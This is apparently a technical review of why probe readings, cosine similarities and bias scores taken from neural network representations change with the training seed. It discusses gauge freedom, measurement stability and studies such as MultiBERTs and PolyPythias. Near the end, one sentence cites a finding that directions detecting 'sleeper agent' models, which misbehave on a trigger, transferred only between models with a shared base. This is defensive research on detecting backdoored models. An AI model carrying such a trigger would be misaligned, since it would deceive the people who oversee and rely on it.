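# Why measurements read from neural networks change with the training seed, and training objectives that stabilise them

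## What a measurement read from a network is, and what a new seed can change

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are right often enough. Researchers also use the intermediate lists as data, to judge whether a language model ties occupations to a gender, how similar two images are, or which type of neuron produced a recording. Nobody designed these numbers to mean anything in particular, and ordinary training rewards only the final output.

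Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices so that a computer can repeat them. If the same network is trained on the same data with another seed, it will usually be about as accurate as before, but a quantity read from its interior may differ. This is a problem for anyone who wants to report the quantity as a fact, because the choice of seed is arbitrary.

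### From input to reading

An analyst chooses a layer at which to split a network. Everything up to that layer is a function h, which maps an input x to a vector h(x), the representation of x. Everything after it is the head c, which maps the vector to the output c(h(x)). In an image classifier, h might cover every layer except the last, and c might be a single matrix that turns a few hundred numbers into ten class scores.

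Researchers commonly read a property from h(x) by fitting a probe, a small model trained on frozen representations to predict that property. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset, and its readout for x is w·h(x) plus the offset. Researchers also use the cosine of the angle between h(x₁) and h(x₂) as a similarity score for two inputs, the direction of w as "the direction" of a concept, and the probe's accuracy as evidence that the representations contain information about the property. In this report, a measurement is any number or label computed from a representation and interpreted as a fact about the input or the model.

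The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and, if the training recipe includes them, random distortions of the inputs and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). It does not change the architecture, the data or the loss. A run is one complete training of a network, and two runs differ only in seed unless otherwise stated.

When a measurement changes between runs, the two networks may be making different predictions, or the same predictions from different representations. The change may also come mostly from differences in how the probe was fitted. These causes need different remedies, but an experiment that retrains the network and probe together cannot tell them apart. Researchers can distinguish them by comparing the networks' outputs on each input and refitting the probe several times on one frozen network.

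### Different predictions behind equal accuracy

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can make different predictions. If each is right on 90 per cent of a test set, they can disagree on as much as 20 per cent of it, because they may err on different inputs. They can disagree even more often on inputs outside the test set.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called the general problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their evidence is old now (the preprint dates from November 2020), but it was an early large-scale test of seeds. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different seeds. On ordinary test images the copies reached 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a spread of only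 0.11 points. The spread was much wider on stress tests, which use inputs unlike the training data. For BERT, a language model that is pretrained on raw text and then fine-tuned for a task, they combined five pretraining seeds with 20 fine-tuning seeds each. The correlation they used to test for gender associations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the resulting models.

No choice of probe or coordinates will reconcile runs that differ like this, because they compute different functions.

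### The same predictions from different representations

Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, separate predictive multiplicity, the spread of predictions across equally accurate models, from representational multiplicity, the spread of their internal activations. They argue that different predictions imply different representations, but that the reverse need not hold. The first implication may not hold at a fixed layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) point out in *Not all solutions are created equal* that a change in a network's function can also occur entirely downstream, with h the same and only c different.

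A network's representations can change while its predictions stay the same. For any invertible matrix D, replacing the representation h(x) with Dh(x) and the head's weight matrix W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh(x) = Wh(x). In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) calls this freedom a gauge, a term from physics.

Rescaling a representation can change measurements read from it without changing the network's output. For example, a network with representation h = (a, b) and head weights (1, 1) outputs a + b. Multiplying the representation by D = diag(2, 1/2) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, giving (2a, b/2). If the head weights become (1/2, 2) to compensate, the output is ½·2a + 2·b/2 = a + b, so the two networks can't be told apart by their outputs alone.

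If a is the quantity of interest, a probe with weights (1, 0) returns it on the original network. The same probe returns 2a on the stretched network, but a new probe fitted there by least squares has weights (1/2, 0) and returns a. Refitting recovers the original reading under any gauge, because w·h equals (D⁻ᵀw)·(Dh). A linear probe therefore has the same set of possible readings on either network, and least squares gives the same one.

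This argument holds only for probes with no penalty on the size of their weights, and many practical probes have such a penalty. Let a and b be uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the fit minimise the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of the probe's weight vector. On the original network, the probes for a and b return 0.91a and 0.91b. Probes refitted after the stretch return 0.98a and 0.71b, because reading a now takes a smaller weight and reading b takes a larger one. The old probes would return 1.82a and 0.45b on the stretched network, so refitting brings the readings closer to the originals but does not restore them.

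The stretch also changes angles and distances. Two inputs with representations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, with cosine 0. The stretch takes them to (2, 1/2) and (2, −1/2), whose cosine is 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88, so inputs that looked unrelated now look nearly alike. The stretch can also change which of two points is closer to a third. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) start at distances 1 and 1.5 from the origin, but after the stretch their distances are 2 and 0.75.

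An arbitrary gauge does not change the outputs or anything computed from them. It also does not change the readings of a refitted, unpenalised linear probe, or which properties a linear probe can recover. It can change single coordinates, lengths, distances, cosines, nearest neighbours, and the readings of penalised probes and probes carried over from another run. If D is a rotation, lengths, distances and cosines stay the same, but single coordinates can still change.

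Cain tested how large the effect can be in a trained network by inserting gauges by hand. On a small network for handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same while the cosine between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average. For each input, the ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of the two sets) of 0.72. This means roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed in place. Cain's reading that 28 per cent of neighbours changed is too high, because the two sets together have more than ten members. On a network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, a gauge that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another changed the nearest neighbour for about 37 per cent of inputs.

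These figures measure how much can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Cain trained no second run for comparison, so they don't show how much a new seed changes, and two runs might in practice have similar coordinates. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does restrict the choice of coordinates, as the section on distances between inputs shows.

Cain also discusses whitening, a repair that needs no retraining. Whitening rescales a representation so that its covariance matrix is the identity. In the example above, it turns (2a, b/2) back into (a, b). It makes any two representations that differ by a gauge the same up to a rotation, so their cosines agree. The drawback is that every direction then counts equally. In the digits network, the covariance had eigenvalues from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnifies the faintest direction about 49 times relative to the strongest.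 If the faint direction is mostly noise, the resulting cosines agree across gauges but measure similarity poorly.

A gauge accounts for only part of the hidden layer's freedom. Braun and colleagues derived all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. The hidden layer's coordinates can undergo any invertible change, and the layer can also carry input directions that are irrelevant to the task, provided the head cancels or ignores them. The hidden representation can then take almost any shape. In one of the paper's examples, the items of a classification task form the outline of an elephant. When the researchers varied the weights among these solutions, the output stayed fixed, but a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. The representation is fixed up to rotation and reflection only among solutions with the smallest norms,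 meaning either the smallest weights or the smallest hidden activations and head weights together.

The same is possible in a nonlinear network. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. They again produced this pattern deliberately, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce it.

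If h gains a new coordinate that the head ignores because c multiplies it by zero, the representation contains new information that no change of coordinates could supply, but the outputs stay the same on every possible input. This undercuts a further claim by Heljakka and colleagues, that a difference in representations always implies some other input on which the predictions differ. A later section covers such unused information.

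In ordinary training runs on three image data sets, Heljakka and colleagues found that low learning rates and large batches were associated with more similar representations and less spread in the predictions. They nonetheless oppose treating the variation as a nuisance. They see each representation as an alternative compression of the data, and argue that researchers should expose the differences because suppressing them also hides a risk of failure on new data. That objection has some force against any method that makes runs agree without giving a reason to prefer what they agree on.

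### The same network with a different probe

Measurements read from a frozen network with a probe can still vary, because fitting the probe is a small training run with its own data sample and seed. How much this matters depends on which part of the probe one reads.

Probe accuracy changes little when the fit is repeated. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) used probes to measure how readily an image's content can be recovered from the intermediate states of a diffusion model, a generator that builds images by removing noise in steps. The study repeated each fit three times, with a new training subset and new probe randomness each time. Across 210 conditions on CIFAR-10, the median standard deviation was 0.75 accuracy points and the largest was 2.09. Across 735 conditions on a set of celebrity faces, the figures were 0.78 and 3.51.

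The direction of the weight vector is much less dependable. If two coordinates of h are nearly equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give nearly the same readings even though they are perpendicular. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found large disagreements in direction in a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. They kept the network fixed and refitted probes on its maze representations with five seeds, each with its own split of the mazes. A probe for walls was 100 per cent accurate, and its directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.79. For five other properties, such as whether a cell is a dead end or lies near the goal, accuracy was 78 to 85 per cent and the average cosine was only 0.02 to 0.19. Random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035.

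Poor fits may account for part of the disagreement behind the low figures. For all five of those properties, the refits were clearly weaker than the paper's main probes (83.5 per cent against 96.6 for dead ends), while for the four properties with steadier directions, the refits were almost as good as the main probes.

The direction can change with the data sample even when the question is well posed. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took internal states from the written-out reasoning of two frozen language models and transplanted them into prompts that demand an immediate answer. They trained a probe to predict from a state whether transplanting it would produce the correct answer. The probe's weight vector varied with the questions in its training set, while the difference between the average successful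 and unsuccessful states stayed stable. Unlike a difference of averages, a classifier's weights also have to cancel noise, which differs from sample to sample.

Fixing the probe's seed hides all of this variation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reran 7,776 probe evaluations on stored activations from language models and reproduced every accuracy exactly. It found differences only from the numerical precision and batch size used when extracting the activations. Rerunning such code will give the same number, but one seed doesn't show how typical that number is.

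### Measurement stability

What it would take for readings to agree across runs needs a definition, and Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, supplies one under the name measurement stability. It starts from a quantity z and a set of contexts in which z keeps its meaning. A learning process then has a set of admissible realizations, which are training runs, data samples or model versions that people intend as measurements of the same z. Each realization gives a measurement function m, together with its own way φₘ of turning an observation o into features. The measurement of z is stable if, for every pair of realizations m₁ and m₂, every observation o and every context k,

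m₁(φₘ₁(o), k) ≈ m₂(φₘ₂(o), k).

The sign ≈ permits whatever changes the scale of measurement permits, such as a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The definition of stability compares readings across seeds and allows the representations to differ. In the two-coordinate example, the refitted unpenalised probe for *a* satisfies the definition and the cosine between inputs violates it. Robustness is a different property, tested by disturbing the inputs to one fixed model. Stability concerns the same observation read from different models, so no test of a single network can establish it. A stable measurement can still be wrong, as it would be with identical thermometers that always show 20 degrees.

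The definition fits best when z is a property of the input. If z is a property of the model, such as its gender bias, two runs with different predictions may have different amounts of it, and a good measurement should then differ between them. Such a difference is evidence that the training recipe has no single characteristic bias, and the measurement may still be sound.

Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from a public set of air-quality readings, to show that standard checks can miss instability. Both models used absolute and relative humidity. Model A also used two chemical sensors, aimed at carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, while model B used two others, aimed at hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Žliobaitė trained the models on the first 60 per cent of the record, skipped the next 20 per cent, and tested them on the last 20 per cent, by which time the relation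 between the sensors and temperature could have drifted.

The two were interchangeable by the usual criteria. Their mean squared errors were similar in both periods, their prediction intervals covered the true temperature about equally often, and their errors grew in much the same way as noise was added to the inputs. Yet the difference between their readings on the same test observations varied systematically with the true temperature, in both size and direction, whereas random error would have scattered around zero at every temperature.

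The passage of time matters to this result because the disagreement between two least-squares models with equal error can follow a straight-line trend on later data, but not on the data used to fit them. On the fitting data, the slope of A's reading minus B's against the true temperature equals the difference between the shares of variance that the two models explain, which is zero when their errors are equal. Žliobaitė plots the disagreement but does not give its size in degrees, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter to someone who wanted to know the temperature.

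The experiment varied the sensors rather than the seed. A new seed would not have changed the results, because ordinary least squares has a single solution unless some inputs are redundant. Models fitted to different sensor sets also may not be admissible realizations of one process, since Žliobaitė elsewhere requires realizations to follow the same stated training protocol, which normally includes the choice of inputs. The paper did not test a remedy, but it advises researchers to train several realizations, report how much their readings differ, and prefer models whose readings agree, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

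## Bias scores from BERT models trained with different seeds

When bias scores differ between seeds, the score may be unreliable or the models may really differ in bias. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that low agreement between seeds does not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers first studied the problem closely on BERT, which was small enough to pretrain many times. The main experiments date from 2021, but researchers have rarely fully pretrained BERT's successors as many times.

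### The embedding association test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, measures bias from the angles between word vectors. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X and Y might be male and female names, and A and B words about careers and families. Each name w has an association

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B,

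which is positive if w lies closer to the career words. The effect size is

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over x in X − mean of s(y, A, B) over y in Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y.

A positive d means that male names lie closer to careers than female names do. A permutation test assesses significance by splitting the names into two equal groups in other ways and counting how often the difference exceeds the original.

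Suppose two male names have associations 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have 0.02 and −0.02. The group means are 0.08 and 0, and the standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.045, so the effect size d is about 1.79, close to its maximum of 2. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.79, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Lowering the two male associations in this smaller set by 0.012 would change d to −1.41. A large effect size can therefore come from cosine differences of about 0.01, and equally small changes can reverse its sign.

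In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the test to sentences and called it SEAT. SEAT puts each word into a plain template, such as "This is Katie", and applies the same formulas to the sentence vectors. On the public BERT model, a test of whether BERT links gender to mathematics versus art gave a p-value of 0.00001, but the nearly equivalent test with science in place of mathematics gave 0.14. They warned that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and that cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in such models.

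### Ten BERT models

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained five copies of BERT Base and five of the larger BERT Large, changing only the seed between copies of the same size.

On many SEAT tests, the effect sizes were positive for some seeds and negative for others, so two researchers following the same procedure could have reported opposite biases. Some tests were significant at the 0.01 level for some seeds but not for others. The results also changed within a single network when the team used the vectors of the target words instead of the vector for the whole sentence.

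The team also ran two tests that don't use angles, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain pairs of matched examples, one with a stereotype and one without, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher likelihood to the stereotyped version. A score of 50 means no preference. On the religion pairs of CrowS-Pairs, BERT Base averaged 68.9 across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.0. On StereoSet's religion pairs it averaged 51.8, so whether the model appeared biased also depended on the test.

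The models' accuracy on standard tasks did not reveal these differences in bias scores. After fine-tuning, the five Base models averaged 91.2 per cent on SST-2, a test of recognising sentiment, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence answers a question, they averaged 92.1 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2.

### Unconstrained angles or small tests?

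Aribandi and colleagues suggest that SEAT is unstable because pretraining rewards BERT for assigning the right likelihoods but does not constrain the angles between sentence vectors. Any arrangement of these vectors works if the rest of the network can extract the likelihoods from it, as with the gauge in the previous section.

Although training leaves the angles free, new seeds may not change them much. Older word-vector methods have the same freedom. The training loss of word2vec depends on the products between word vectors and a second set of context vectors, so applying a gauge to one set and undoing it in the other leaves the loss unchanged. Yet Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, found that gender-bias scores from such vectors were mostly consistent across 32 seeds. For most words the intraclass correlation was above 0.6,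 meaning that the seeds added little variation compared with the choice of gendered word pair, such as father and mother. Different scoring formulas often disagreed, so they may not measure the same thing, even though their scores were repeatable.

The amount of training text may matter here. Du and colleagues used collections of 137 to 527 million words. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) used three seeds on a newspaper collection of about 0.7 million words. Any two of the resulting lists of the ten nearest neighbours of "international" shared only about four words. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) also resampled the documents. No word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" in all seven runs on court opinions. They recommend averaging similarities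 over many resampled training sets.

For BERT, SEAT's sign might change for a simpler reason. When Aribandi and colleagues clustered the sentence vectors, the concepts that SEAT compares often did not form separate groups. If BERT's vectors barely distinguish pleasant from unpleasant sentences, the true effect is near zero and the measured sign is mostly noise. Repeating SEAT on whitened vectors would have helped to separate this from the effect of a gauge, but the paper does not include that test.

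Unconstrained angles also cannot explain why the likelihood scores changed. Small test categories might explain it, since seven of the nine in CrowS-Pairs have only 60 to 172 pairs. If the model's choices on different pairs vary independently across seeds, the standard deviation of a score is at most √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the average score as a fraction and N is the number of pairs. The table compares this limit with the results for BERT Base.

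| Test and category | Pairs | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds | Limit for independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 516 | 54.4 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 105 | 68.9 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, nationality | 159 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, disability | 60 | 69.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 1,508 | 57.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| StereoSet, religion | 156 | 51.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
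| StereoSet, all | 4,226 | 57.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Independent flips are enough to explain the changes in bias scores in six of the nine CrowS-Pairs categories and in all of StereoSet. They also fit the paper's finding that the five models often split three to two on a pair, as they would if they scored its two sentences almost equally.

The religion score varied by more than the limit, but this is weak evidence on its own. Religion is the most variable of the nine categories, five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and it was only 2.1 for BERT Large. The result for CrowS-Pairs as a whole is stronger evidence. With 1,508 pairs, independent flips would give a standard deviation of at most 1.3, but the observed value was 2.8. Many pairs must have moved together in the same direction, so a longer test of the same kind would not have removed the variation.

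### Twenty-five seeds

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 copies of BERT Base that differ only in seed, and studied gender bias in how models resolve pronouns. They trained a small classifier on frozen BERT representations to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on Winogender, which has 720 sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation r, across occupations, between the classifier's gender preference and the gender balance of each job in the United States.

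Accuracy was 62.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2, but r ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Angles are an unlikely cause of this variation, because the team trained new classifiers for every network, and classifiers can adapt to a change of coordinates.

The classifiers have their own seeds, so the team trained five on each network. The averages for the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the averages of groups of five classifiers chosen at random from all the networks. Most of the variation therefore came from pretraining. As a further check, the team trained 25 more classifiers on each of five networks. Four of the networks looked more alike than before, but the fifth remained different. Its r was 0.57, against 0.37 for the network they compared it with (p = 0.009). At least some of these runs seem to differ in bias,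 as this test defines it.

### The Multi-Bootstrap and the number of seeds

Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to judge a training recipe from a limited number of runs. It starts from a grid of results with a column for each seed and a row for each test example. It draws columns at random with replacement until it has as many as before, does the same with the rows, and computes the average score on the new grid. They repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of the averages estimates the uncertainty from having only some of the possible seeds and examples.

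The method can also compare two recipes. If both start from the same checkpoints, it uses the same seeds for both in each draw, so differences between checkpoints largely cancel. If the recipes have separate runs, it draws their seeds independently. The p-value is the fraction of draws in which the difference has the wrong sign.

For large samples, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

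σₛ²/nₛ + σₓ²/nₓ,

where nₛ and nₓ are the numbers of seeds and examples, σₛ is the standard deviation of the true score between seeds, and σₓ is the standard deviation between examples after averaging over seeds. Adding test examples reduces only the second term. The proof covers scores that are averages over examples, such as accuracy. The team expects the method to work for many other scores too, and applied it to the correlation r.

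The number of seeds needed to support a claim depends on the size of the difference. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5 per cent level, two separately trained recipes need about 2(2.8σₛ/δ)² seeds each. With the Winogender value of σₛ = 0.11, each recipe needs 5 seeds for a difference of 0.2, 19 for 0.1 and 76 for 0.05. These estimates do not include uncertainty from the test examples, so the real requirement is higher. A paired comparison usually needs fewer seeds.

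### What counterfactual data augmentation changed

Sellam and colleagues used the method to test counterfactual data augmentation, which randomly swaps gendered pronouns such as "he" and "she" in the training text to weaken their link with occupations. They trained each of the 25 networks for another 50,000 steps on the altered text. Average r fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy hardly changed. The original networks received no extra steps on ordinary text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the swapped pronouns.

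The treatment lowered measured bias for most seeds, but the score still depended on the seed. After treatment, r ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so a treated network could score worse than an untreated one trained with a different seed. Someone comparing one network of each kind could conclude that the treatment increases bias.

The team then trained 25 networks on the altered text from the start. Their average r was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the networks that received the short treatment, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.132). Bootstrapping over only the seeds, which treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, lowered the p-value to 0.005. Bootstrapping over only the occupations gave a p-value of 0.053. Ignoring the limited list of occupations would have led to a confident but unsupported claim. More seeds alone would probably not have settled the question, because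 the occupations left so much uncertainty.

### Newer models

Recent studies find both stable and unstable bias scores. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) report that gender-bias scores vary widely across seeds for language models of up to 410 million parameters. They attribute this variance to poor benchmarks rather than real differences, but do not test this explanation.

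In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested the small-sample explanation on a speech recogniser built around a language model. They measured gaps in error rates between groups of speakers, using the model's outputs rather than its representations. Across six fine-tuning seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection.

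They then enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, which cut the uncertainty from the choice of recordings by a factor of nine. The ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's still varied almost as much across seeds, with its standard deviation falling only from 1.27 to 1.22, so the small test set had not caused the variation. However, most of the variation came from seeds that did worse overall, and only 4 per cent of the variance remained after the team adjusted for the overall error rate. Their main measure, the gap between ethnic groups relative to overall error, kept 81 per cent of its variance after the same adjustment, so on that measure the seed did affect how unequally the model treated the groups.

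The seed mattered less with more training data. With 460 hours of speech, it mattered more than the design choice under study, the amount of audio compression, in 23 of 30 comparisons. With a larger and more varied 960 hours, it mattered more in only 6. Training for three passes over the 460 hours instead of one increased the variation between seeds.

Other fine-tuning results varied less across seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that scores for cognitive biases in language models varied moderately across three seeds, and that their averages correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a score for how far fine-tuning shifts a Llama model's internal bias had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds.

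A seed can also control the random choice of words when a trained model writes an answer. On one prompt about gender and emotion, *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) found that scores varied across these seeds from 1 to −1, the full range from bias to its opposite. Repeating the questions and averaging the scores can reduce this variation without retraining.

In each fine-tuning study, all runs start from the same pretrained network, so they share most of what the model has learned and probably much of its coordinate system. The stable Llama score shows that fine-tuning can leave a bias measure almost unchanged, but not that two separately pretrained Llama models would have similar scores. In the BERT experiments, pretraining was the larger source of variation.

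## Linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe yields three easily confused measurements: its accuracy on held-out examples, its reading for each input x (w·h(x) plus an offset), and the direction of its weight vector w.

Suppose one run represents an input as (a, b), and a second run represents it as (−b, a), with a head that compensates for the rotation. A probe for a has weights (1, 0) in the first run and (0, 1) in the second. Both probes return a on every input, so their readings and accuracies are identical, but the cosine between their directions is 0. Using the weights (1, 0) in both runs would give a cosine of 1, but in the second run the probe would return −b, which may be unrelated to a.

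Real runs do not differ by such a clean rotation, so only experiments can show how stable each measurement is.

### Accuracy across pretraining seeds

The PolyPythias, the language models that van der Wal and colleagues used in their bias tests, are well suited to this question. They come in five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten runs of each. The seed changes the initial weights and how the software shuffles documents and packs them into training sequences.

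The team fitted probes for seven linguistic tasks, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. Each probe takes a weighted average of a token's representations across all layers and predicts its label. Training minimises

expected cross-entropy + KL(p(θ) ‖ q(θ)),

where θ stands for the probe's weights, p is the distribution that training learns over them, and q is a prior that favours sparse weights. The sum is a description length: the cost of transmitting the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the cost of describing the probe. A probe that merely memorises labels therefore scores badly. The team reported this length relative to that of a probe on the untrained network, along with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

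Both measures followed similar paths across seeds. They began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

The models' answers agreed less well. On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's kappa between each run and the seed 0 run settled at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It had peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. The team suspects that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer at that point.

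The paper also reports that the angles between probes from successive checkpoints of one run fall to about 20 degrees late in training. These angles do not show whether directions agree across seeds.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest size, were outliers. Their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their training loss had sudden spikes. The team sorted checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, such as their norm. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order, while these two fell back to earlier ones. They left the usual order long before their accuracy dropped, but the team needed at least 120,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, so the method would save little computing time. When averaging a measurement over the ten largest models, it is worth checking whether these two runs account for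 most of the spread.

Probe accuracy also seems to change little with the seed in image classifiers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained copies of the classifier ResNet-18 with different seeds and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and a boundary between finely and coarsely textured regions. Probes for the same concept and layer typically reached similar accuracy across seeds. The texture result is weak evidence because its validation set had only 20 images, so each image accounted for five percentage points of accuracy.

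Stable probe accuracy may be weak evidence of what training has fixed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depend on two hidden variables. Once an untrained network with random weights had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both variables from it almost perfectly. They then trained networks of 1,024 units to output the two variables. The probes' R² was 1.000 with or without weight decay, but the geometry of the representation differed, with the variables accounting for 99 per cent of its variance with weight decay and only 78 per cent without. A probe can also succeed on information that the network's own head does not use, as the next section explains.

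### Comparing readings and directions between runs

Konz and colleagues did not compare their probes by cosine, because each network may have its own coordinate system. As with the stretched network, a probe gives the same readings under any gauge D if its weights change from w to D⁻ᵀw, but the cosine between w and D⁻ᵀw depends on D and can take almost any value.

A low cosine between directions from separately trained networks is therefore no evidence that the networks represent a concept differently, because we would expect a low cosine whenever the coordinate systems are unrelated. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. To compare directions, a researcher first has to fit an alignment map on inputs that both networks have processed. The section on single coordinates covers alignment by independent component analysis.

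A researcher can compare readings without such a map by running both networks on the same inputs, applying each network's own probe and correlating the two lists of scores. Correlation ignores differences in scale and offset, which are compatible with measurement stability.

Accuracy sets a lower limit on how well readings from different runs agree. If each run's readings have correlation ρ with the true property, their correlation with each other is at least 2ρ² − 1. For ρ = 0.95 the limit is about 0.81, so the two probes must give similar readings. For ρ = 0.7 it is −0.02, so they could give uncorrelated readings. Equal accuracy across seeds therefore doesn't show that a weak probe's readings agree, and checking this requires comparing the readings directly.

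### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Companies regularly replace a language model with a version fine-tuned from the same weights. If fine-tuning preserves the old coordinates, a probe from the old model can work on the new one without an alignment map. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with probes that detect harmful requests. The probes came from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text from its stronger model R1.

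The probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe. Tsatsos measured the probes' AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC of the unchanged probe differed from its base-model value by only −0.011 to +0.027.

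The AUC can stay stable despite the angle because a probe's reading changes only when a representation moves along w. Suppose the two classes form equally sized round clouds, and the line between their centres turns by an angle θ away from w. Their separation along w then shrinks by a factor of cos θ. For 30 degrees, this factor is 0.87, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90.

The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the distilled models than in their bases, which hid part of the loss from reusing the probe. Across all eight successors, a newly fitted probe had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused one. On the distilled models, the reused probe kept 88 to 98 per cent of the new probe's separation, more than the 82 to 86 per cent predicted by cos θ. Some of the rotation may therefore have been at right angles to w, but the chat models did not consistently exceed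 the cos θ prediction, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

The angle did not reliably show whether the probe still worked. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts during distillation. The angle also depends on how each coordinate is scaled. With raw activations, the cosine for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out, because a few coordinates had very large values. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model removed most of this variation.

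The level of the scores was less dependable than their order. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a second collection. This failure occurred on the base models, so rotation did not cause it. Changing the model also had an effect. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign when run on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent when run on the distilled models. AUC would not reveal a shift in level, since adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

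Successful transfer also doesn't show that the probe detects harm. On XSTest the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on OR-Bench the margin was as small as 0.03 for one model. Part of what transferred was probably sensitivity to alarming language.

These results, like those of the fine-tuning studies of bias, do not show what would change with a new pretraining seed. Tsatsos cites an earlier Anthropic finding that directions for detecting "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave on a trigger) worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases.

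### Carrying a probe to an unrelated model

Separately trained models need an alignment map, and a probe has to pass through it in the right way. Suppose researchers fit a matrix M and an offset c that predict model A's representation from model B's, so that h_A(x) ≈ M·h_B(x) + c. Substituting this into A's probe gives

w_A·h_A(x) ≈ (Mᵀw_A)·h_B(x) + w_A·c.

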